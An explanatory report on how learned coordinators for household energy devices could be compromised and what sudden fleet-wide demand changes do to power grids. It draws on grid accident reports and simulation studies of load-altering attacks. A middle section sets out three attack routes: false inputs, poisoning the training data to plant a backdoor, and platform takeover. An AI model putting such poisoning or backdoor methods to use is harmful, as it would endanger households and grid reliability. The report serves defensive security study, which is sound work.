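# Adversarial Compromise of AI Coordinators for Household Energy Devices

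## What is a learned coordinator, and what does it control?

Many home batteries, car chargers, heat pumps, thermostats and water heaters now receive instructions over the internet from a company outside the house. This company, called an aggregator, combines the small changes each device can make and sells the total to electricity markets, utilities or grid operators. The combined fleet is usually called a virtual power plant. Tesla's *What Is a Virtual Power Plant?* (2025) describes the two basic actions devices can take, which are shifting when they use electricity and discharging stored energy. When ten thousand car chargers pause together, the grid operator doesn't need to get that amount of power from a generator.

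The coordinator is the software that decides what each device should do. It sends commands through a platform, which consists of the servers, accounts and communication links between the coordinator and the devices. A learned coordinator learns its decision rule through training, on data or in simulation, rather than having a programmer write it. Researchers have proposed many learned coordinators for fleets of household devices, usually trained with reinforcement learning.

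Adversarial compromise means that somebody turns the coordinator against the households or the grid it serves. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, or the frequency of the alternating current drifts. A fleet of devices large enough to help keep them matched may also be able to upset that balance.

### From a market signal to a car charger

Kraken is a software company whose clients include Octopus Energy and EDF. Its *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) describes how its platform manages electric car charging in Britain. If a driver plugs in at six in the evening, the coordinator uses market and grid data to work out the cheapest and greenest hours of the night, and delays charging until then. Kraken also enters its household devices, as a group, in two national schemes: the Capacity Market, which pays for power that will be available in a shortage,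 and the Balancing Mechanism, through which the system operator buys changes in supply or demand close to real time.

Kraken's platform usually sends a command to the manufacturer's cloud service, which passes it to the car or charge point. Kraken uses open standards where it can, but much of the work has gone into building custom connections, one manufacturer at a time. It also takes live readings over home Wi-Fi from about as many smart meters as it has cars and chargers, because the national metering system delivers its data only in overnight batches. An instruction to a single car can therefore depend on computers belonging to a market operator, an aggregator, a carmaker and a household.

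The chain is shorter where one company makes both the device and the software. Tesla's slide deck *Distributed batteries participation model* (2023) describes such an arrangement in Texas, where about 400 of the company's Powerwall home batteries took part in the wholesale market as two groups, one in Dallas and one in Houston. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, deals with them through a scheduling company. Every battery sends its readings to Tesla, which adds them up. ERCOT apparently works from Tesla's total rather than from the individual batteries, so it depends on Tesla for information about the fleet.

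The Vermont utility Green Mountain Power owns nearly 9,000 Powerwalls. After a new dispatch signal, their response is visible in the returning data within four or five seconds, according to Tesla's *How Utilities Are Deploying Powerwalls to Deliver Customer Resilience and Grid Services*.

The coordinator's job may be spread over several machines, and the centre does not always decide everything. In the 2022 QCon SF talk *Tesla's Virtual Power Plant*, Tesla engineers described sending weather forecasts, emission forecasts and other inputs to the batteries, where software on the device makes the decision. Owners also keep control of the reserve they hold back for power cuts and can opt out at any time, according to Tesla's *Virtual Power Plants Worldwide*.

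### How reinforcement learning would decide

Reinforcement learning finds a decision rule by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to raise its total score over time. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on such systems, sets out the standard terms. The parked car illustrates them well enough.

At each step, say every hour, the coordinator receives an observation: the time, the electricity price, the forecast for the night, the car's reported charge, and the hour at which the driver usually leaves. The state is the actual situation, which the coordinator cannot see directly. It includes the battery's true charge and the fact that the driver is leaving at four tomorrow to catch a flight.

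It then takes an action, such as charging at full power or waiting. The action earns a reward, a number that the designers have chosen to express what they want. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions; in the general case it gives a probability for each possible action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting a little less:

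G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

An invented example shows why the sum of rewards matters. A car needs 14 kilowatt-hours by seven in the morning, which takes two hours on a 7-kilowatt charger. Electricity costs 30 pence per kilowatt-hour until eleven at night and 10 pence afterwards. The reward for each hour is minus the cost of the electricity, with a £10 penalty if the car is short of charge at seven. Ignoring the discount, charging at six in the evening gives a return of −£4.20, and waiting until after eleven gives −£1.40. Never charging looks best hour by hour because it costs nothing, but the penalty makes its return −£10. A program that has tried all three often enough will settle on waiting, even though nobody programmed it to wait until eleven.

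Coordinating a whole fleet is harder, because if every car on a street waits for the same price drop, they all start charging at eleven. Designers would have to add a term for the combined load to the reward, and the best action for one car would then depend on what the others are doing. The number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous, which is a large part of the appeal of deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of situations and actions.

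Wu and colleagues distinguish two main ways to train the network. Value-based methods estimate the total return each action will lead to and pick the action with the highest estimate. They generally suit problems with only a few options, such as charge or pause. Policy-based methods directly adjust the rule for choosing actions, and work better for continuous choices, such as a power level between zero and seven kilowatts.

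Early in training the program's actions are close to random, so training starts in a simulator rather than in real homes. The simulator models cars, weather and prices, and can run through thousands of nights in a short time. Researchers often use CityLearn, which simulates a neighbourhood of buildings with batteries. After that the operator can freeze the policy or keep retraining it on records from the live fleet. Retraining helps when tariffs change or customers buy new kinds of car, but it also lets data from people's homes influence the policy, which matters for one of the attacks below.

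### What companies run and what researchers propose

Companies routinely control fleets of household energy devices remotely, but systems that use reinforcement learning to make the decisions are much harder to find outside research papers.

Tesla's *Energy Support* lists machine learning, forecasting, optimisation and real-time control algorithms as components of the company's control software. EnergyHub, which runs programmes for more than 150 North American utilities, has a feature that keeps the reduction in demand steady over several hours. With a simple instruction to thousands of thermostats, demand would drop sharply at first, but the reduction would then fade. EnergyHub's *Q1 2026 product spotlight* (2026) attributes the steadier reduction to an "AI-driven optimization engine" that uses thermal models and data from more than 2.6 million devices. Kraken also mentions AI in its announcements.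 The label "AI" could cover reinforcement learning, but it fits the more conventional arrangement at least as well.

In the conventional arrangement, one model forecasts the night's prices, solar output and household demand. A separate program, the optimiser, then searches for the cheapest schedule that meets a list of written constraints, for example that the car must be full by seven and the street's cable must not carry more than its limit. Only the forecast is learned. An engineer can read the constraints and change one without retraining anything, which is probably one reason companies like the method. Such a system is not strictly a learned coordinator, but it shares a weakness with one. If the forecast is wrong, the optimiser will produce a schedule suited to conditions that do not occur.

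The proposals go further. *Adaptive multi-agent reinforcement learning for dynamic pricing and distributed energy management* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes several learning programs that would set prices and manage energy across a network of virtual power plants. The paper comes from the Chengdu branch of State Grid, China's state-owned grid company, so the interest extends beyond universities. *Two-Stage Optimization of Virtual Power Plant Operation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with a more traditional mathematical method to run a virtual power plant that includes many electric cars.

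Google and its DeepMind laboratory have used reinforcement learning to run cooling equipment in large buildings. That involves a single plant with one set of instruments, whereas a household coordinator may have to manage a hundred thousand homes with different devices and unreliable Wi-Fi. Companies with large household fleets publish little about their control methods, and their public descriptions do not establish that reinforcement learning issues the commands. Some may use it, in whole or in part, without disclosing it. It is safer to assume that the fleets exist but that fully learned coordinators for them are still mostly proposals.

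### How large the fleets are

Kraken's household fleet grew quickly in 2025. It had 270,000 controllable devices in March. Kraken's *Residential VPP hits 2GW* (2025) reported more than 500,000 in July, and by December its *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) put the household part of its portfolio at 2.5 gigawatts, alongside 3.2 gigawatts of generation and large batteries. In North America, EnergyHub's *How VPPs turned grid strain into grid strength in 2025* reports over 2.5 million devices and 3.4 gigawatts. Sunrun, which installs solar panels and batteries on American homes, has enrolled more than 110,000 batteries in over 80,000 Californian households (Sunrun, 2026).

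| Fleet | Date | Devices | Stated power | Power per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken, household devices | March 2025 | over 270,000 | over 1,700 MW | about 6.3 kW |
| Kraken, household devices | July 2025 | over 500,000 | over 2,000 MW | about 4 kW |
| EnergyHub, all programmes | end of 2025 | over 2.5 million | over 3,400 MW | about 1.4 kW |
| Sunrun, California batteries | July 2026 | over 110,000 | up to 425 MW | about 3.9 kW |

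The last column divides total power by the number of devices. Kraken's 6.3 kilowatts per device in March 2025 is close to the full power of a home car charger, so the total looks like the power of all the devices running at once. But on an ordinary evening, most cars are away or already full. EnergyHub's lower figure would fit a fleet with many thermostats.

The fleets usually deliver much less than they could in principle control. EnergyHub dispatched 3,140 events in 2025 and shifted a little over 38,000 megawatt-hours in all, or about 12 megawatt-hours per event. Its whole fleet, at the stated 3.4 gigawatts, would shift that much in about 13 seconds. Most events evidently involved a small part of the fleet, as one would expect when each utility calls on its own customers. An outside evaluation credited a new service from the thermostat maker ecobee with 108 megawatts in the summer of 2025,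 and the company put the potential at 2.8 gigawatts, about 26 times as much (ecobee, 2026).

Home batteries come closer to delivering their stated power. On 29 July 2025, several aggregators in California discharged their customers' batteries together from 7 to 9 p.m. in a test ahead of the late-summer heat. Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla, Sunrun hail ‘win-win for the household and the grid’* (2025) put the combined fleet at 535 megawatts and reported a visible dip in the demand left for the rest of the grid to meet. Sunrun's share averaged more than 360 megawatts over the two hours. The test is good evidence that very many household devices will act together on command.

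In June 2026 Sunrun (2026) announced an agreement with Tesla and the thermostat company Renew Home to offer 16.8 gigawatts to data centres and utilities. According to a footnote, this figure, the largest in circulation, adds the rated power of the installed batteries to the demand that thermostats could shift in a single peak hour. It covers devices that the three companies already manage across the whole country, not a single fleet under one coordinator. In Virginia, where data centres are especially dense, the three companies had a little over 300 megawatts ready for use.

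Household fleets also make up a minority of US virtual power plant capacity. pv magazine's *The virtual power plant era has arrived* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of nearly 40 gigawatts in total in mid-2025, with only about a tenth historically coming from homes and the rest from factories and commercial buildings.

The same caution applies to Sweden, whose figures recur in the research on attacks. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) uses an official estimate of 1,747 megawatts of flexible capacity in 2025, rising to 8,000 megawatts in 2030. The estimate comes from *Främjande av ett mer flexibelt elsystem* (2023), a report by the Swedish energy markets inspectorate (Energimarknadsinspektionen), the national grid operator and two other agencies. It is a December 2023 forecast of the power that various resources could make available for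 at least one hour in winter, not a count of devices under an aggregator's control.

Much of this capacity is also outside households. Large batteries make up nearly 1,000 megawatts of the 2025 figure. More than half of the 2030 figure, almost 4,400 megawatts, is hydrogen production, which depends on industrial projects going ahead as planned. Heat pumps, car charging, cars that feed power back to the grid and small batteries make up roughly 560 megawatts in 2025 and 2,150 megawatts in 2030, including heat pumps in commercial premises. For heat pumps, the agencies assumed that a fifth of the capacity in normal use would be available in 2025 and half in 2030, because most existing pumps could not be controlled remotely. Household capacity is clearly expected to grow, but the 2030 total of 8,000 megawatts is almost four times the household figure.

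### Three routes of compromise

Wu and colleagues sort attacks on reinforcement learning by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. For a household fleet, grouping attacks by the access an attacker needs and the part of the system that goes wrong as a result is more useful, and gives three routes.

The first is false inputs, or an observation attack, in which the attacker alters the measurements, prices or forecasts that a finished policy receives. The attacker needs access to a data source or a link that carries the data, but doesn't need to be able to change the software or send commands. If a false price of 10 pence arrives at six in the evening, the policy in the earlier example starts charging at six, which would have been the right action had the price been true. The policy and platform both work as designed, and only the observation is false.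 The attacker can obtain only commands that the policy would give for some observation, and once true data return, the policy bases new decisions on them.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker needs access to something the policy learns from: the simulator, the stored records of the live fleet, or the calculation of the reward. The resulting policy is corrupt and can keep making bad choices even when every later measurement is accurate, until the operator notices and retrains it on clean data. A poisoned policy may also behave well nearly all the time. Planted behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present is called a backdoor. A company's exposure depends a good deal on whether it retrains its policy. A policy trained in a clean simulator and then frozen learns nothing from household data, so nobody can poison it through that data.

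In a takeover, the attacker gains the power to send commands through the platform, for instance by controlling an operator's account or a server. The attacker does not need to deceive or corrupt the policy, because its choices no longer matter. Myrén and colleagues warn that an attacker who reaches an aggregator this way could control hundreds or thousands of devices at once. An attacker can also use a manufacturer's cloud service to control devices of that brand. Only limits in the devices and any checks between them and the attacker still restrict what the attacker can do. In March 2025 Kraken listed among its plans a design in which the devices themselves would authenticate commands, to protect against a compromise of the cloud services.

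Takeover works just as well against a fleet that runs on conventional optimisation or a fixed timetable. False inputs and poisoning can also affect a conventional coordinator through its forecasting model, but its written constraints still limit the commands it can issue after a bad forecast. An intruder may use more than one route, since somebody with wide access to a platform could probably alter the training records too.

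## What happens to a power grid when many devices change their demand at once?

The cause of a sudden imbalance between supply and demand makes little difference to a grid in the first few seconds. If car chargers drawing 1,000 megawatts all switch on together, the frequency falls much as it would if a power station of that size had failed. The best evidence of what grids can withstand therefore comes from operators' reports on accidental failures of power stations and cables, such as those described below.

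### Frequency and inertia

The large generators in conventional power stations spin, and all those on one grid turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is nominally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing power at first comes automatically from the generators' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

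Inertia is this built-in resistance to a change of speed. Operators measure it as the kinetic energy stored in the rotating machines, and it determines how fast the frequency starts to change:

initial rate of change = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the power imbalance and E is the stored kinetic energy. The factor of 2 arises because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so machines that lose 1% of their speed lose about 2% of their energy.

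An accident in Sweden supplies real values. Svenska kraftnät's *Driftstörningen den 26 april 2023* (2023), a report by the national grid operator, describes how staff preparing for maintenance north of Stockholm opened the wrong switch while current was flowing through it. Two unrelated faults in the protection equipment let the resulting short circuit last for seven seconds. Voltage in the region became so low that two reactors at the Forsmark nuclear plant disconnected automatically, and the grid lost 2,130 megawatts within about half a second. The Nordic grid, which joins Sweden, Norway, Finland and eastern Denmark, held 191 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy at the time. The formula gives

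50 × 2.13 / (2 × 191) ≈ 0.28 hertz per second.

At that rate the frequency would have fallen from 50 to 49.3 hertz in two and a half seconds. It took about eight seconds, and the frequency fell no further, because reserves had started to act. The formula holds only for the first instant, and it probably also overstates this case a little. The low voltage had already reduced demand enough to push the frequency up just before the reactors disconnected, so the net imbalance was smaller than the reactors' output.

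A grid can use very little of this stored energy. All 191 gigawatt-seconds would replace the two reactors for a minute and a half, but a fall from 50 to 49.3 hertz releases less than 3% of it, which covers the missing power for those same two and a half seconds. After that, something other than inertia has to supply the missing power.

The number of seconds gained from inertia depends on what is generating at the time. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries usually connect through power electronics, which do not slow down and release energy as a heavy turbine does. *Nordic Grid Development Perspective 2023* (2023), by the Nordic grid operators Energinet, Fingrid, Statnett and Svenska kraftnät, shows that the same loss of supply makes the frequency fall faster and further when inertia is low. In its simulation of 2027, sources connected through power electronics supply about 5% of the power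 in one hour of the year and 64% in another. Newer "grid-forming" electronics can imitate inertia, but at the time of the report they had only just come on the market, and not yet for wind or solar plants.

### Reserves and the secured loss

Reserves are generators, batteries, cables and consumers contracted to change their output or demand when the frequency moves. The fastest act automatically. Svenska Kraftnät's *Integrering av vindkraft* (2013), a study of wind power, describes two kinds in the Nordic grid. One responds as soon as the frequency leaves 50 hertz and corrects small, everyday deviations. The other responds only when the frequency drops below 49.9 hertz and is meant for accidents. Operators have since added a third kind, which responds in about a second and which they buy when they forecast low inertia.

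On 26 April 2023 the grid operators expected enough inertia, so they had bought none of the third kind of reserve, but they had 600 megawatts of the first and 1,450 of the second. As the frequency fell, automatic controls on the direct-current cables to other grids added about 600 megawatts, and standby gas turbines added another 500. Control-room staff then started a further 200 megawatts of turbines and called on slower reserves, 2,431 megawatts in all, to free the fast ones for another accident. The frequency settled above 49.9 hertz after about 12 minutes. About 7,600 megawatts of the slower reserves had been offered but not used.

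Operators decide how much fast reserve to hold based on the worst single failure that could occur. This failure sets the secured loss, the largest sudden loss the grid is operated to survive within its frequency limits. The secured loss in the Nordic grid that morning was 1,400 megawatts, and the accident exceeded it by half. Trains, traffic lights and broadcasts around Stockholm were disrupted, but Svenska kraftnät attributes this to the low voltage and does not think the fall in frequency interrupted anyone's supply.

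Two earlier Nordic accidents, which Myrén and colleagues summarise from operators' reports, had similar results. In 2011 the Oskarshamn 3 reactor in Sweden disconnected, removing 1,400 megawatts of supply. The frequency dropped to 49.36 hertz in about ten seconds and was back at 49.8 within 25 seconds. In February 2023 the flow on NordLink, a cable between Norway and Germany, unexpectedly switched from 1,375 megawatts in one direction to 300 megawatts in the other. This created an imbalance of 1,675 megawatts, and the frequency fell to 49.41 hertz. The frequency fell less in 2023 even though the loss was larger, so the size of a loss is at best a rough guide to the fall, which also depends on inertia, the reserves on hand and the frequency just beforehand.

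The grid therefore does not necessarily fail when a loss exceeds the secured level. But the way operators calculate that level may overlook household fleets. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) explains that the British standard lists the failures to prepare for, each involving a single piece of equipment such as a generating unit, a reactor or a direct-current link. The list does not include thousands of small devices that share the same software or settings, although such devices can fail together, as some did that day.

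### How a lightning strike cut off a million customers

On 9 August 2019, National Grid ESO, which then ran the British electricity system, was holding enough reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 megawatts. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts because of an instability in its turbine controls, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant shut down, removing another 244 megawatts. About 150 megawatts of small generators on local networks also disconnected, as operators expect when lightning hits a major line. The combined loss of 1,131 megawatts was more than the reserve could cover.

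The falling frequency then caused a further loss of about 350 megawatts of generation. Many small generators had a protective device that switched them off if the frequency changed too fast, because this can mean that the local network has been cut off from the main grid. National Grid ESO puts the stored energy at 210 gigawatt-seconds, for which the formula gives an initial fall of about 0.13 hertz per second. Its analysis found that parts of the system had probably reached 0.125 hertz per second, enough to set off some of these devices.

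The grid had now lost 1,481 megawatts, nearly 50% more than the secured loss, but the reserves still stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz. The frequency had begun to recover when, about a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing another 210 megawatts when all the fast reserve was already in use. Some equipment also unexpectedly switched itself off at 49 hertz, and the net effect was like losing another 200 megawatts of generation. At 16:53:49, 76 seconds after the lightning, the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz.

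At that point load shedding began. Relays on the local networks automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls to set levels, to save the rest of the system. Disconnecting the first block was enough. It removed 931 megawatts, about 3% of national demand, and cut off some 1.1 million customers. The frequency was back at 50 hertz within five minutes of the strike, and everyone had power again by 17:37.

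Some of the worst disruption was on the railways and had little to do with the load shedding. About 60 trains on lines around London shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although their specification required them to keep running. Half of them could not move until a technician arrived with a laptop, and the main stations had to close for several hours because of overcrowding.

A few weeks earlier, on 1 July, a cable from Belgium failed while delivering 1,000 megawatts to the British grid. Demand, inertia and reserves were similar, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 hertz because the grid was prepared for a loss of that size. In the later, larger accident, the grid got through the first stage but ran into trouble when one failure set off others and the fast reserve ran out.

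The Nordic grid also starts to shed load at 48.8 hertz, so the April 2023 accident left a margin of half a hertz. Myrén and colleagues write that disconnections become necessary below 49.5 hertz and use that figure as the stability threshold in their simulated attacks. All three Nordic accidents would count as failures by that standard, but the frequency did not come near the load-shedding level in any of them.

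### When demand disappears

A fleet that suddenly stops drawing power causes the opposite problem. Operators have less experience with it, because they have traditionally planned for the loss of large generators. The best evidence comes from data centres in northern Virginia.

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line, and repeated automatic attempts to reconnect the line produced six short voltage dips within 82 seconds. During these dips, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traced most of this loss to a common setting. Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute, so about 1,260 megawatts dropped off together at the third dip.

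The equipment responded together without coordination among its owners because it all followed the same rule and detected the same voltage, much as the British generators had reacted to the same fall in frequency. If a manufacturer gave all its devices identical settings, a household fleet could also change its demand all at once without a command from its coordinator.

The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to as much as 7% above its nominal level because the lines were carrying less power, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. NERC did not consider either rise a danger to reliability but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

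On 22 July 2026 a power line in the same area failed, and about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand moved to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings for PJM, the regional grid operator. PJM had never seen a larger event of this kind. Nearly 3,000 megawatts switched first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused about 1,100 more to switch. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. Six days before the event, US regulators had ordered NERC to write binding standards for such sites, but rules on how large a disturbance data centres must stay connected through are not due until 2027.

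| Accident | Sudden change | Furthest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic grid, 2011 | 1,400 MW of supply lost | 49.36 Hz |
| Great Britain, 1 July 2019 | 1,000 MW of supply lost | above 49.5 Hz |
| Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | 1,481 MW of supply lost, then 210 MW more | 49.1 Hz, then 48.8 Hz |
| Nordic grid, February 2023 | 1,675 MW imbalance | 49.41 Hz |
| Nordic grid, April 2023 | at least 2,130 MW of supply lost | 49.3 Hz |
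| Virginia, July 2024 | about 1,500 MW of demand lost | 60.047 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | about 3,800 MW of demand lost | 60.092 Hz |

The Virginian figures look mild because the grid there is so large. PJM alone was supplying almost 100,000 megawatts when the 2026 accident began, and it is only part of a grid that covers most of eastern North America. The same change in demand would disturb a smaller grid more. Myrén and colleagues note that Sweden has never recorded a large sudden fall in demand, and that its reserves for reducing supply are slightly smaller than those for increasing it. Nuclear plants are a particular concern because they also have to cope with the higher frequency that a fall in demand causes. Arvidsson, Benjaminsson and colleagues (2025) judged the Nordic reactors generally robust but found that extreme scenarios could exceed what they can withstand (*Impact of Over-Frequency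 Events on Nordic NPPs*).

### Overloaded lines

The location of the devices hardly affects frequency, which is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but it matters a great deal for the lines. Current heats a line, and every line has a limit to the power it can safely carry. If a line carries too much for too long, its protection disconnects it and the power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload in turn, so a grid can fail even when it has ample generation.

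A sudden change in demand redirects power within seconds. In the 2026 Virginia accident, the net flow between PJM and its neighbours rose from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in half a minute as surplus power spread into the surrounding grids. Wharton reports no overloaded lines.

Spare line capacity helped in Sweden too. When the Forsmark reactors disconnected, much of the replacement power had to come from hydroelectric plants elsewhere, and it could only help if the lines had room to carry it. The main lines from the north into the region were using 62% of the capacity open to trade, which left about 2,400 megawatts free. Svenska kraftnät calls this a favourable starting point and writes that the system would have been in a very different position without such margins.

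A sudden rise in demand can also overload local equipment. A street's transformer is sized on the assumption that neighbours rarely all use their largest appliances at once. If every electric car in the street starts charging at eleven, the transformer may overload even if the national grid's frequency barely changes.

### The rebound

Many devices only postpone their demand when they are switched off. A heat pump that has been off for two hours leaves the house cooler, and a car that missed two hours of charging still has to be full by morning. When the devices come back on, they may all draw power at once and push demand above its normal level, an effect called the rebound.

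Demand can rise well above its usual level when many heating or cooling devices restart together, because they normally run at different times. In an invented example, a thousand heat pumps each draw 2 kilowatts and run for 20 minutes in every hour. At any moment about a third of them are on, drawing roughly 670 kilowatts in total. If they are all switched off until every house has cooled below its thermostat setting, all thousand come on when they are allowed to restart. Demand is then 2,000 kilowatts, three times the usual level, and stays there until the first houses are warm. The pumps may continue to switch on and off in groups for some time, until differences between the houses spread out their running times again. Pumps that can vary their power would probably reduce the effect.

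The accident reports show that operators worry about demand returning all at once, although they contain no measurements of a rebound from household heating. NERC found no significant problem when the data centres reconnected in 2024, but it warned that an uncontrolled return could cause trouble in future and recommended that operators agree with large customers how fast those customers may reconnect. In Britain, local network companies may not reconnect customers after load shedding until the system operator tells them to. On 9 August 2019, the system operator gave those instructions region by region over 18 minutes.

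A coordinator can stagger the return of a household fleet in the same way, by letting the coldest houses or the cars with the least charge draw power first. After a takeover, the operator may have to shut down the platform to stop the attacker, and would then lose the tool it normally uses to spread out the rebound.

### Surges that operators expect

British households have long changed their demand together without harm. During popular football matches, millions of television viewers wait until half-time to switch on the kettle or open the fridge. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting swing, known as the TV pickup, at several gigawatts. That is more than the British grid lost in total during the August 2019 accident, which cut off 1.1 million customers.

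The operator knows when half-time is, so it can have generators ready. People also switch their kettles on over a few minutes, so reserves that take a minute to start are still useful. Those reserves would be too late for a drop like Hornsea's, which took a fraction of a second.

Scheduled virtual power plant events are predictable, like the surges in demand when many people boil kettles at once. Californian aggregators, for example, set the two-hour window in advance when they discharged their customers' batteries together in July 2025. Maleki and colleagues point out that the danger is a change of similar size that nobody anticipates. A compromised coordinator could cause one using the same devices.

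## What do studies of load-altering attacks find, and why do they disagree?

Researchers can't test a load-altering attack on a working grid, so most of what they know about the effects comes from computer simulations. The results vary widely. In one simulation, a 1% rise in demand blacks out most of Poland. In another, a large North American grid survives a 30% rise, although it sheds load and its regions drift to different frequencies. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers built into their models, and some comes from what they counted as a successful attack.

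### From overloaded lines to blackouts

The definition dates from 2011, when Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia, in *Distributed Internet-based Load Altering Attacks against Smart Power Grids*, described attempts to change loads over the internet in order to overload lines or unbalance supply and demand. The loads they considered were data centres, appliances that a utility switches directly, and appliances that respond to a price. One Florida utility could already control 1,000 megawatts of directly switched appliances through 800,000 remote switches. They also noted that a false low price could raise demand in thousands of homes at once, which is an early description of an observation attack.

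Their model was a standard test grid with 24 nodes, the points where lines meet generators or customers. It covered only the steady flow on each line after supply and demand had settled:

flow from node i to node j = Bᵢⱼ × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

B is an electrical property of the line, and θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end. The model did not include frequency, and therefore had no inertia or load shedding. An attacker could double the demand from 50 to 100 megawatts at eight of the nodes. With no protection, one line carried more than 440 megawatts against an assumed capacity of 400.

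The main question of the paper was about defence. If αᵢ is the share of the vulnerable load that the operator protects at node i, and Cᵢ is the cost of doing so, the operator's problem is to

minimise Σ Cᵢ(αᵢ), while keeping every line within its capacity even if the attacker switches on all the unprotected load.

In the test grid, protecting half the vulnerable load at two nodes and 22% at a third was enough, at 10.2% of the cost of protecting everything. This result depends heavily on the grid's line capacities. Six nodes needed protection when the capacities were 310 megawatts, but only one did at 430 megawatts.

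In *Grid Shock*, Dabrowski, Ullrich and Weippl (2017) studied how an attacker could disturb grid frequency. Their attacker controls millions of infected computers and, in some versions, thermostats and kitchen appliances. They measured how much computers, screens and printers could change their power use, then simulated the grid of continental Europe as if all its generators were one machine. The model included inertia, the slight fall in demand when frequency drops, and fast reserves sized for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. It did not include failures spreading from line to line.

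Dabrowski and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it disconnected any customers, power plants or major lines. Load shedding on the European grid starts at 49 hertz, and the simulated frequency reached that level after changes of less than 4% of total demand. They estimated that an attacker would need between 2.5 and 9.8 million infected devices. The low end looks doubtful because it corresponds to a change of 3,000 megawatts, which the grid's reserves are meant to cover, and the load shedding in the study followed larger changes.

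In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) modeled how an attacker who controlled many air conditioners, water heaters and similar appliances could affect two unrelated grids. To study frequency, they used a very simplified nine-node model of the western North American grid, with 315 megawatts of demand. When demand rose by 30%, all the generators disconnected to prevent damage and the whole grid went down. The model included this generator protection but not the load shedding that is supposed to act first.

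To study line failures, Soltan and colleagues used data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008, each with roughly 3,000 nodes. In the 2008 version, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail one after another and cut off 86% of demand. The same rise in the 2004 version caused one line to fail and no outage. Even a 10% rise did less damage in the 2004 version, with 11 failed lines and a 46% outage. Soltan and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference is that the lines were already closer to capacity in 2008. Small random increases and decreases in demand that roughly cancelled out were enough to cause an 85% outage in the 2008 version, so that grid must have been very close to its limits already.

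They also found that a 5% rise in demand at peak hours increased the cost of running the Polish grid by about 5% in the mildest case and 20% in the worst, depending on the number and prices of reserve generators. Costs can rise this way without any equipment failing, so the dispute about blackouts hardly affects this finding.

### The same attacks with the protections switched on

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, objected that the earlier models left out defences that grids already have. They simulated a 15% rise in demand on the nine-node grid. When they calculated only line flows, one line failed. When they also modelled frequency, but not load shedding, every generator disconnected and the grid blacked out. When they included load shedding as well, the grid cut 15% of demand, the frequency recovered, and all lines and generators kept running.

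They then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Their program calculated the frequency at each node in the first seconds, then the flows and voltages once the grid had settled. It removed any equipment that would disconnect under those conditions and repeated the calculations until nothing more disconnected. It included four protections: generators disconnecting when the frequency is too high or too low, load shedding, relays that respond to excessive current, and relays that respond to abnormal voltage. The attacker fully controlled the compromised devices, which were spread evenly over the grid and all acted at once.

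| Change in demand | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1% rise | Frequency fell from 60 to 59.875 Hz and no protection acted |
| 10% rise | The grid shed 5% of demand and no further lines overloaded |
| 30% rise | The grid shed 25% of demand and its regions drifted to different frequencies |
| 30% fall | A quarter of generation disconnected and the frequency returned close to 60 Hz |

The 10% case amounts to about 8,200 megawatts, which Huang and colleagues count as more than eight million air conditioners. They concluded that a total blackout would be very hard to cause, though they did not claim that the attacks were harmless. Customers would lose power, and a grid split into regions would be more vulnerable to the next fault. Load shedding also cuts off some of the devices the attacker controls, so each repeated attack would be weaker.

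Huang and colleagues were surprised that the Polish grid model collapsed after a 1% rise in demand, because a grid is supposed to survive the loss of any single component. Texas, for example, holds at least 2,700 megawatts of reserves against the loss of its nuclear units, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues took the collapse as a sign that the Polish model did not meet this rule. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that extra demand across a grid strains different lines than the failure of one generator does, so a grid could survive the failure but not the extra demand. Huang and colleagues thought this unlikely for a 1% rise, since few lines would then carry much more than 1% extra power. Their argument seems stronger for a grid in ordinary condition, though it does not rule out a collapse in a grid that is already in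 trouble.

Much of the disagreement about lines comes down to how quickly an overloaded line disconnects. The cascade model that Soltan and colleagues used removes a line as soon as it exceeds its rated capacity. Huang and colleagues used the equation for a real type of relay, in which the delay depends on the overload:

T = 0.05 × 0.14 / ((I / Iₜₕ)^0.02 − 1) seconds

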